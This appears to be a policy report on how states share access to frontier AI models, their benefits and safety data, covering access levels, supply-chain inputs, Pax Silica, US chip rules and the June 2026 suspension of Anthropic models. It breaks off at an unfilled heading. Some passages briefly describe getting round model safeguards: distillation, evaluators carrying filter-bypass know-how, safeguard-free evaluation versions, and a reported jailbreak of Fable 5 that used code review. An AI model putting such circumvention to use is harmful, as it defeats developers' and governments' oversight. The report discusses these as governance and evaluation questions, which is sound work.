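# Sharing access to frontier AI models, their benefits and their safety data among states

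## What do access, benefit-sharing and safety-relevant data mean for AI models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in very few countries build them. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) named the United States and China as the two main producers, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. The group has hardly grown since. According to a 2026 opinion column in Business Standard, *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, China is the only real competitor to the United States, and France's Mistral has lost a good deal of ground.

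Most other countries use AI models developed elsewhere. Indian companies have built products on both American and Chinese models, choosing whichever offered the best mix of capability, cost and performance, according to Business Standard's *Why China's AI model export rethink may force India to revisit AI*. That freedom looked less secure after June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models and, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, Chinese officials began to discuss limits on Chinese models.

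The risks of frontier AI models cross borders more easily than the models themselves. A model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers or develop a biological weapon can do harm far from the country that released it. Dennis and colleagues add that such harm could fall hardest on low- and middle-income countries, which have the least to spend on prevention and response. So a state with no frontier developer still wants both to use the technology and to know whether it is safe. What it could ask for, and what a producer state could grant, depends on what "access", "benefit" and "safety data" mean in practice.

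### Levels of access

Access to a model can mean anything from using it in a chat window to storing a copy on one's own computer. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into three choices: which part of the model a developer opens up (its outputs, its training data, its weights), what people may do with that part (query it, inspect it, retrain it), and which people may do so. They also warn against treating access as a single scale from closed to open, since someone with access to one component can sometimes extract information about another. The levels below run roughly from less control to more, but an evaluator may well be able to inspect more of a model than a customer who is allowed to retrain it.

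At the public interface, a user types into a chat application, or a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). The user can ask questions and build products, but sees only the model's outputs, and the developer's ordinary safeguards stay on. A competitor who collects enough outputs can train another model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Chinese releases partly to tighter blocks on distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic and partly to new American limits on overseas data centres, so the delays alone do not show how much distillation had helped. A developer can close an account at once but cannot take back outputs the customer has already stored.

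Managed access also runs through the developer's servers, but only approved users get it. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, only to chosen organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the companies that may use it for defensive security work. It also reports that roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software may use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic said it restricted access because such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. By June it was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

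OpenAI's Daybreak programme varies both safeguards and model access by user tier. Ordinary customers get standard safeguards, while verified defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier get fewer refusals on several general models. Daybreak Red members also get fewer refusals on the newest models and may apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model closed to everyone else.

An approved user can do more damage than a member of the public, by misusing the model or letting its findings leak. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2026, and a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker. Access is also easy to withdraw. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, a predecessor, Mythos 5, became unavailable, and the company later restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government approved. A foreign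 user of managed access therefore depends on both the developer and the developer's government.

Evaluators need something else again. These are independent testers and AI security institutes, the government bodies that test AI models. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester has to find out whether it lacks the knowledge or merely refuses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe the usual remedies: a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse, a switch that turns off the filters on prompts and answers, and a view of the model's written reasoning. They sort evaluator access by depth:

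- Black-box access lets the tester send queries and read outputs, with or without safeguards.
- Grey-box access opens some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and allows some retraining.
- White-box access opens the internal states and training signals in full, and lets the tester change how the model learns.

Deeper access lets testers find dangers that queries miss, but it also leaks more information. A tester may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from word probabilities alone, and might recover some of the weights by reverse engineering if given white-box access. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain much of this leakage by keeping the weights on their own servers or by having evaluators work on site. Accounts can expire automatically, but evaluators keep what they have learned about getting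 past a filter, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

In practice, outsiders get much less access than these options would allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries. The UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is the appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

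The right to fine-tune a model lets the holder train it further on the holder's own examples. A health ministry might use it to improve answers in a language that the developer neglected. Usually the customer uploads data and the developer adjusts a copy of the model on its own servers, where it can still switch the copy off. Fine-tuning is risky because it can bring out behaviour that safety training had suppressed, and evaluators ask for it for the same reason. Training examples that bring out such behaviour are worth stealing. Kembery and colleagues nonetheless suggest fine-tuning through an API as a reversible way to meet needs that might otherwise be a reason to release the weights.

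A hosted copy of a model runs in a data centre inside the user's country or on a government's own machines. This puts the weights, the numbers learned in training, outside the developer's premises, and each new site is another place from which someone could steal them. Location only partly determines who controls the model. TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer* quotes an industry executive who lists five points of control: where the data rests, where the model runs, where the weights are, who holds the encryption keys, and who operates the software that directs requests and checks identities. A vendor that can still update the model, change its safeguards or revoke access remains in charge, and a foreign-owned data centre remains subject to the owner's home law. Whether the developer can withdraw a hosted copy depends mostly on who holds the keys. If the host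 holds both the keys and the machines, the developer must rely almost entirely on its contract.

The last step is possession of the weights. Given enough computing power, anyone with a copy can run the model without asking permission, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A model is open-weight when its developer lets anyone download the weights. This kind of access is the most useful for a country that wants independence. It also makes local applications cheaper to build. Dennis and colleagues cite India's national AI programme, a core part of which is developing home-grown applications on open models. But the access is permanent, and Kembery and colleagues warn that a poor decision anywhere creates risks everywhere, indefinitely. A private transfer to one government would be narrower, but a promise to delete a file is hard to check. The limits under discussion in Beijing would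 cover open models but, The Decoder reports, may apply only to future ones. They could do little about models already downloaded around the world.

### What states could share, and why

A producer state could offer more than model access. Dennis and colleagues use "AI benefit-sharing" to mean any effort that helps people in other countries gain from AI, economically or otherwise, or gain from it sooner. Their study, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI and often called the GovAI report, distinguishes three kinds of benefit.

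Development resources are the computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods needed to build AI. They let a country build for its own needs, but they work poorly in isolation. Chips do little for a country that lacks engineers or reliable electricity. Computing power rented over the cloud appeals to givers because they can increase, reduce or end the grant.

Access to advanced AI systems lets recipients use them without paying to develop them. Governments could subsidise access, or companies could charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues estimate that this was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. A discount would not have helped the roughly one-third of the world's people who had no reliable internet connection.

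Money is the most flexible benefit, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on something else. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and pay the proceeds into foreign aid or a global fund. The record of foreign aid gives reason to doubt that they would share much, since in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income.

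Markets can be relied on to spread AI only if governments let companies sell to whom they like, and the restrictions of 2026 have made that much less safe to assume than it was when the GovAI report came out. The report takes seriously the objection that markets make sharing arrangements unnecessary. At the time, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and prices were falling fast.

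The motives for sharing matter because they favour different arrangements. People who care about growth want AI to raise incomes and improve health and schooling in poorer countries, and may not mind who owns the model. Ownership matters a great deal to people who care about technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it sees fit. Geopolitical motives are mainly those of producer states, which may share to win allies and markets, to draw other countries into common safety standards, or to make losing an AI race seem less damaging. A subsidised subscription that the giver can cancel serves growth and geopolitics quite well, but it may be worse than nothing for self-determination, because the recipient comes to rely on a service that a foreign government can use as leverage.

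The hope that sharing will calm an AI race is less well founded. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which encourages the follower to race harder.

### Safety-relevant data

Safety-relevant data consists of the results and methods of dangerous-capability tests, reports of incidents, and evidence on whether safeguards work. Most of it originates with the model's developer.

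| Kind of data | What it contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores, thresholds and transcripts from attempts to get dangerous help out of a model | The developer, for its own tests; an outside evaluator or AI security institute, for the tests it ran |
| Test methods | Prompts, tools and retraining that draw out a capability; sample sizes and margins of error | Whoever designed the test |
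| Evidence on safeguards | How often filters catch or miss harmful requests; known ways around them | The developer, and evaluators who have attacked the safeguards |
| Incident reports | Records of misuse, malfunction or escape from controls | The developer, when the model runs on its servers; otherwise the user or the victim |

The last row does not show that once people run downloaded weights on their own machines, the developer has no logs, and perhaps nobody who would want to report has them either.

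Developers can share safety-relevant data in more or less detail. A developer may only attest to something, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. It may also hand over full reports and transcripts. The detail matters because a score alone can mislead. Charnock and colleagues point out that reporting only results with the safeguards on makes a model look safer than it will be once someone finds a way around them. An evaluator also needs to know what went into the training data and what tools the model had during the test.

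But the most complete transcripts may contain details of a pathogen or a working method for defeating a filter, and nobody can take that information back once a foreign agency has read it. Redaction, confidentiality agreements and supervised viewing reduce the danger but also limit what the reader learns.

### Access and benefit-sharing as a bargain

Access and benefit-sharing (ABS) is a legal exchange in which a provider grants access to a resource and receives a share of what others make from it. Suppose a new strain of influenza appears in a country with no vaccine factory. The country's laboratory sends a virus sample abroad, and a manufacturer develops a vaccine from it and must supply a certain number of doses in return. States have had a similar arrangement for pandemic influenza since 2011.

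When countries share pathogens, the country with the outbreak gives access to the pathogen and gets doses in return. With AI, a country without frontier developers wants to receive access to the finished model and has to offer something else in exchange, perhaps an input that developers need or a credible promise to keep the technology secure.

A full agreement would set obligations on access, benefits and safety. A producer state would promise to give agreed users abroad a stated level of access to certain models and to cut them off only on stated grounds. It would also owe benefits in the form of resources, affordable use or money. Recipients would guard what they receive and report incidents, and producers would test their models and share what they learn. The GovAI report suggests making benefits conditional on compliance with safety rules. That condition can be enforced only if the provider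 can still withdraw something, so a state that has already handed over the weights would need to hold back some other benefit, such as computing power or money.

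## Which countries hold the inputs that frontier AI needs, and what can they bargain for?

A country with no frontier developer may still own something that developers need. Its bargaining power depends less on its market share than on how long a producer state would take to find another source. That time can only be estimated, and the best guide is usually how long a comparable factory or machine took to build.

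### The inputs and their holders

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells them. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with it only in older types. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with the technology in about 2019, so a state starting from nothing might well need more than ten years to build its own machines, and a state copying a known design somewhat less. The Netherlands still has less bargaining power than this monopoly suggests. ASML relies on German optics and an American light source, which gives the US government a say in where the machines go. Machines already in chip factories would also keep running after a sales ban, at least until they needed parts or servicing.

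American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, which suggests that replacing even part of the supply would take four or five years. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If South Korean supply stopped, Micron could not replace it without building new factories, which takes several years. Taiwan and South Korea could probably do more damage in the first few months of a dispute than the Netherlands could, because developers buy new chips all the time, whereas Dutch lithography machines last for years. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States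 for their defence, which makes such a dispute hard to imagine.

China is the main holder of critical minerals. In the mid-2020s it refined roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and produced nearly all the primary gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* notes this dominance and China's new willingness to use chokepoints as leverage. A refinery takes several years to build, and a new mine often takes more than ten. Chipmakers use only small quantities of many of these materials, so stockpiles can cover part of the gap until new supply is available. Many countries have ore but no refineries, which gives them much less bargaining power than their reserves suggest.

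Electricity and sites for data centres are easier to replace. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and land. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly cited among the top ten importers of AI chips in the 2020s, as data centres went up there to rent computing power to Chinese companies. A large data centre takes perhaps one to three years to build, or longer where the grid is full, and several countries usually compete for the next one. Demand could also fall for reasons outside the host's control. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent comments by President Trump about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad, though it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

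Capital is even easier to replace, at least for the largest companies. A developer that loses one investor can usually find another within months. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for the leading computing cluster cost $3 billion in 2025 and will cost almost $21 billion by 2028. It projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion over the same period. Gulf sovereign wealth funds can pay for a good part of that, but so can bond markets and the profits of American technology companies, which were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

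Training data gives states little leverage over general-purpose models, since most of what developers need is already public on the internet. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the expensive part is expert labelling, which companies usually commission privately. States can still withhold unpublished material, such as health records or archives in languages with little text online. A developer might never find a substitute for a national health database, but it can sell a good model without that data, and once it has copied the data it has no technical reason to keep paying. Skilled people are scarcer than data. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, yet a democratic government can hardly forbid them to emigrate.

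Access to large markets is hard to replace, since no producer could quickly find another group of customers the size of the European Union or India. Overseas customers accounted for 75% of American semiconductor sales, according to SIA (2024), though the share may have changed. SIA is the industry's trade body and had an interest in the figure because it was arguing for narrow export controls. But a government that blocks a frontier model also takes it away from its own companies, which will complain long before the developer runs short of money.

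The United States and China control more of these inputs than any other country. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. By their figures, the United States had capacity equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. American companies also dominate chip-design software. So a country that withholds minerals or machines from the United States may be unable to buy the chips they help make. China is in a stronger position than other states that hold inputs because it has both minerals and its own frontier models, though it still lacks the best lithography machines.

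### Pax Silica

The United States has brought many of the other countries that hold these inputs into Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It follows similar American efforts, such as the Minerals Security Partnership of 2022, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its founding Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. About half of the newcomers joined around a summit in Washington on 25 June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties, while MLex's *US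 publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new countries.

The commitments are mostly statements of intent. In the copy of the Declaration that the Lithuanian government posted online, signatories agree that they should cooperate in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They also want to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, which in practice mainly means Chinese exports. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August, covers wider access to AI and better digital infrastructure. MLex reports that its signatories also commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The United States therefore obtained some support for its views on AI law as well as on supply chains.

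In return, the Declaration's signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technologies behind the AI economy. This promise does not oblige anyone to deliver a particular model or number of chips. Members may gain more from the investment and bilateral deals that come with membership. Answering a question in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, pointed to a separate AI Acceleration Partnership with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

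The Philippines hopes to attract investment and has offered a 4,000-acre industrial site for advanced electronics manufacturing, which would be the first that any member has developed. It expects to sign a framework agreement before the end of 2026. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes a controversy over the site's possible environmental damage and displacement of farming and fishing communities. Those communities would bear much of the harm, while investors and the national government would decide how to use the gains.

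European governments had a different grievance. The EU and several European states signed in late June 2026, while Washington was denying allies its most capable models, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan reposted in early July. The arrangement looked one-sided because Europe was helping to supply an industry whose best products it could not use.

The dates support the complaint only in part. Washington lifted its export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, within about a week of the signing, and the EU already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But Europeans still had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. It is unclear whether the signatures had anything to do with the change. The United States had not broken a promise, since the Declaration's signatories had agreed only to try. The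 restrictions had applied to foreign nationals generally, so even founding members such as Japan, which had signed six months earlier, were not exempt.

European governments can fairly regret signing in exchange for a promise of effort when they wanted something specific, but they gave up little. The Dutch government still decides on ASML's export licences, and a European Commission spokesman said the EU's legislation was not negotiable. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments were concluding that they should join Pax Silica, work with American technology where possible and build around it where not.

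The seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. No EU state signed it, and joining later than the founders does not by itself explain why, since India, Qatar and the UAE also joined later. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, calls AI "super intelligence", as American official documents now do under an executive order. It recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, adoption in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, supply-chain security hubs, and security and resilience. Several of these groups could discuss access to frontier models, but it is not the stated subject of any of them.

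### The American chip rule of November 2026

On the day of that signing, the US Commerce Department announced a rule that tightened control over chips in two signatory countries and put chip designers in a third at a disadvantage. The rule addresses a gap in earlier controls, which barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips but let them rent time on such chips in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

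The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Officials will consider applications case by case. A data centre that already serves such companies has 90 days to obtain a licence or may face export restrictions later. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

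"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips the restricted companies can access, including those in separate data centres that are linked and work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large order between such sites. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, by comparison, has 24,000 processors, so the threshold covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

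Exporters must also ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule when their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A Malaysian operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 may therefore need American permission to take on a new Chinese customer in 2027.

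The second part of the rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips, whatever their use, to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS regards them as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries under such requirements at about 45. In the five new countries, recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files reports, so a Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor must wait for a licence that an American-owned competitor may not need.

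Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day of the announcement. The UAE, another signatory, also needs licences for most chips but has a presumption of approval. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israel's chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" designers under the rule and will have trouble getting advanced chips manufactured unless BIS has already approved them. Membership of the coalition has evidently not brought a general exemption from American chip controls, though it may have helped individual members in less visible ways.

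Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and which, according to BIS, the government never enforced. Under that rule, eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, arms-embargoed countries would have faced refusal, and every other country would have had a national allowance. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default allowance as 790 million TPP, or roughly 49,000 H100s at the conversion above. Governments that made security commitments could have had it increased by up to 100%. Countries that would have had an allowance must now negotiate without a published schedule showing, at least roughly, what a security promise would earn. The repeal also removes a control on exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

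The Commerce Department also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Host states can easily offer this kind of disclosure, and it may become a condition of receiving any chips.

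It is uncertain how firmly the United States can enforce all this. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), whether existing law supports every part of the rule, and a court might agree. The firm also notes that the old rule would have let exporters ship more than 24 million TPP without a licence as a small order, so the new threshold of 12 million TPP is stricter for data centres with Chinese customers.

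### What an input is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why replacement time matters. Suppose a model is worth 100 to a producer state with a certain input and 60 without it. The state holding the input could earn 10 by selling it elsewhere. A deal adds 40 in value for the producer and costs the holder 10, leaving a surplus of 30. If they split the surplus equally, each gains 15. The producer pays the holder 25, which covers the 10 it gave up and its share of 15, and keeps 75.

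If the producer develops a substitute that makes the model worth 85 without the holder's input, the deal adds only 15, the surplus falls to 5 and the payment falls to 12.5. The holder now gets half as much for an input that is just as useful. Each point the producer adds to its fallback lowers the payment by half a point, and once the fallback passes 90, no deal benefits both sides. The equal split is a convention, and a patient party could get more than half of the surplus, or a desperate one less.

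A country that holds one of these inputs therefore has a reason to make a deal early, before new factories and mines open. But an early deal is risky if the country gets managed access to a model in return, because the model's producer can withdraw access once it has the machines or minerals. A country that supplies long-lived inputs such as lithography machines would do better to deliver them in stages, or to keep control of spare parts and servicing for as long as the access is meant to last.

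Several holders could in principle demand more by acting together, but this is harder when the producer can use one holder's input in place of another's. Two countries offering similar data-centre sites will underbid each other until the payment approaches 10, the sum each could earn elsewhere. If they agreed to hold out for 25, either could gain by secretly accepting 24. The five-country licence list strengthens this temptation, because a country that cooperates with Washington may hope to leave the list while its neighbours stay on it.

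Where the producer needs both inputs, say lithography machines and memory chips, the holders may ask for too much. Suppose the model is worth 100 with both inputs but only 60 if either is missing. If each holder asks for the 25 that a single holder would get, the producer is left with 50, less than the 60 it would have if it refused both. A joint negotiator would account for what both holders could earn elsewhere, calculate a surplus of 20, and obtain 30 for the pair. But the Netherlands and South Korea would then have to agree on how to divide the 30, and one might prefer a defence guarantee while the other prefers access to a cyber model.

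Pax Silica makes such an agreement among holders less likely. It brings them together under the leadership of the United States, the strongest producer state, and the valuable terms seem to come from bilateral deals. A government that joined a common front against Washington would risk its own deal. Abecassis and colleagues propose that such countries pool their resources to build a frontier model of their own. Even a model that fell somewhat short might help, since a country with a tolerable alternative needs the producer's model less and can ask more for its inputs.

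The threat of retaliation lowers the payment a holder can bargain for, because it makes a failed negotiation worse for the holder. Suppose the producer can credibly threaten to cut off chips or impose tariffs, which would leave a holder that refuses to supply 20 worse off. The holder's fallback drops from 10 to −10. The surplus rises to 50, since both sides now have more to lose if talks fail, but the holder's equal share is added to a much lower fallback, so the payment falls to 15.

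| Illustrative case | Producer's fallback | Holder's fallback | Surplus | Payment to holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, no retaliation | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Good substitute | 85 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Retaliation costs the holder 20 | 60 | −10 | 50 | 15 |
| Good substitute, same retaliation | 85 | −10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Retaliation costs the holder 20 and the producer 8 | 52 | −10 | 58 | 19 |

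Retaliation usually also hurts the state that imposes it, as in the last case, which restores some of the holder's bargaining power. American chip companies, for example, lose sales when the US government cuts off a customer. A threat that would hurt the producer as much as the holder would leave the payment at 25, even if it were credible.

The United States and China can each do the other serious harm, so they have reached a truce that both have to keep renewing. In late 2025, China suspended new controls on rare-earth exports, and the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

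## Who decided which countries got the most capable models in 2026?

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, the company alone chose who could use its most capable model. By July the White House had a large say in the choice, and a foreign bank or ministry that wanted the model needed the goodwill of both Anthropic and the White House. Congress passed no law on the matter during those months. The administration relied on informal requests, an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme, and an export-control order that lasted 18 days.

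### Company lists and quiet vetoes

Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. A company may legally decline to sell, so nobody abroad had a right to join.

Anthropic then proposed to add roughly 70 companies, and the White House refused, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and worried that more users would leave less of it for the government. No known law gave them a veto. Anthropic may have judged that it was not worth fighting the decision, because the Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk.

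Foreign institutions had uneven access to frontier models in May. Anthropic denied EU regulators access to Mythos, Semafor reported, while OpenAI said it would give the EU its own latest model and France's Mistral discussed a similar cybersecurity model with European banks. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests that the meeting helped, but nobody has published what the two discussed. It is also unclear whether Washington had any part in Anthropic's decision to refuse the EU. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first.

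### Executive Order 14409

In May President Trump postponed an order that would have created a voluntary reporting system for advanced models, saying that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. Its text, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

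1. Officials develop a classified test of those capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

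An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself bind companies. This order states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer can legally ignore the procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps if a major developer does not take part.

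The main difficulty for other countries is the phrase "trusted partners". Just Security observes that the order never defines it. The order also does not specify how long the partners' early access lasts, or when and on what terms anyone else may use the model. It mentions no allies or foreign governments. Its examples of organisations that should get help with cyber defence are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which suggests that its drafters were thinking about American infrastructure.

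### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, went to a much smaller group. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

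Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specifics, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. According to a summary of Lawfare's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, the government said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon possible. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

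Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the June letter came from the Commerce Department. BIS, the department's export-licensing bureau, can tell a single company by letter that it needs an export licence, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022, and the June letter looks like a use of the same power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes the letter's justification, which refers to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, the wording of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The letter can apply inside the United States because showing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as sending it abroad, which is known as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*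 calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

It is unsettled whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS's old advice was that renting out computing power was not an export because the provider ships no "commodity, software, or technology to the user", as WilmerHale quotes it. Similarly, someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The government could argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the question seems never to have reached a court.

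The government withdrew its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies (first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place (Fortune, 2026). Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

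Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 went only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic had planned to extend Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal reported that the company was still coordinating with the US government about access for domestic and international partners. Anthropic was therefore waiting for the government's agreement, although no export order still barred it from serving a foreign bank. Its promise to cooperate on future protocols and the threat of a new order seem to have worked much like a licence requirement.

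OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and changed course at the government's request. OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", in a statement quoted by RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

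### The trusted partner list

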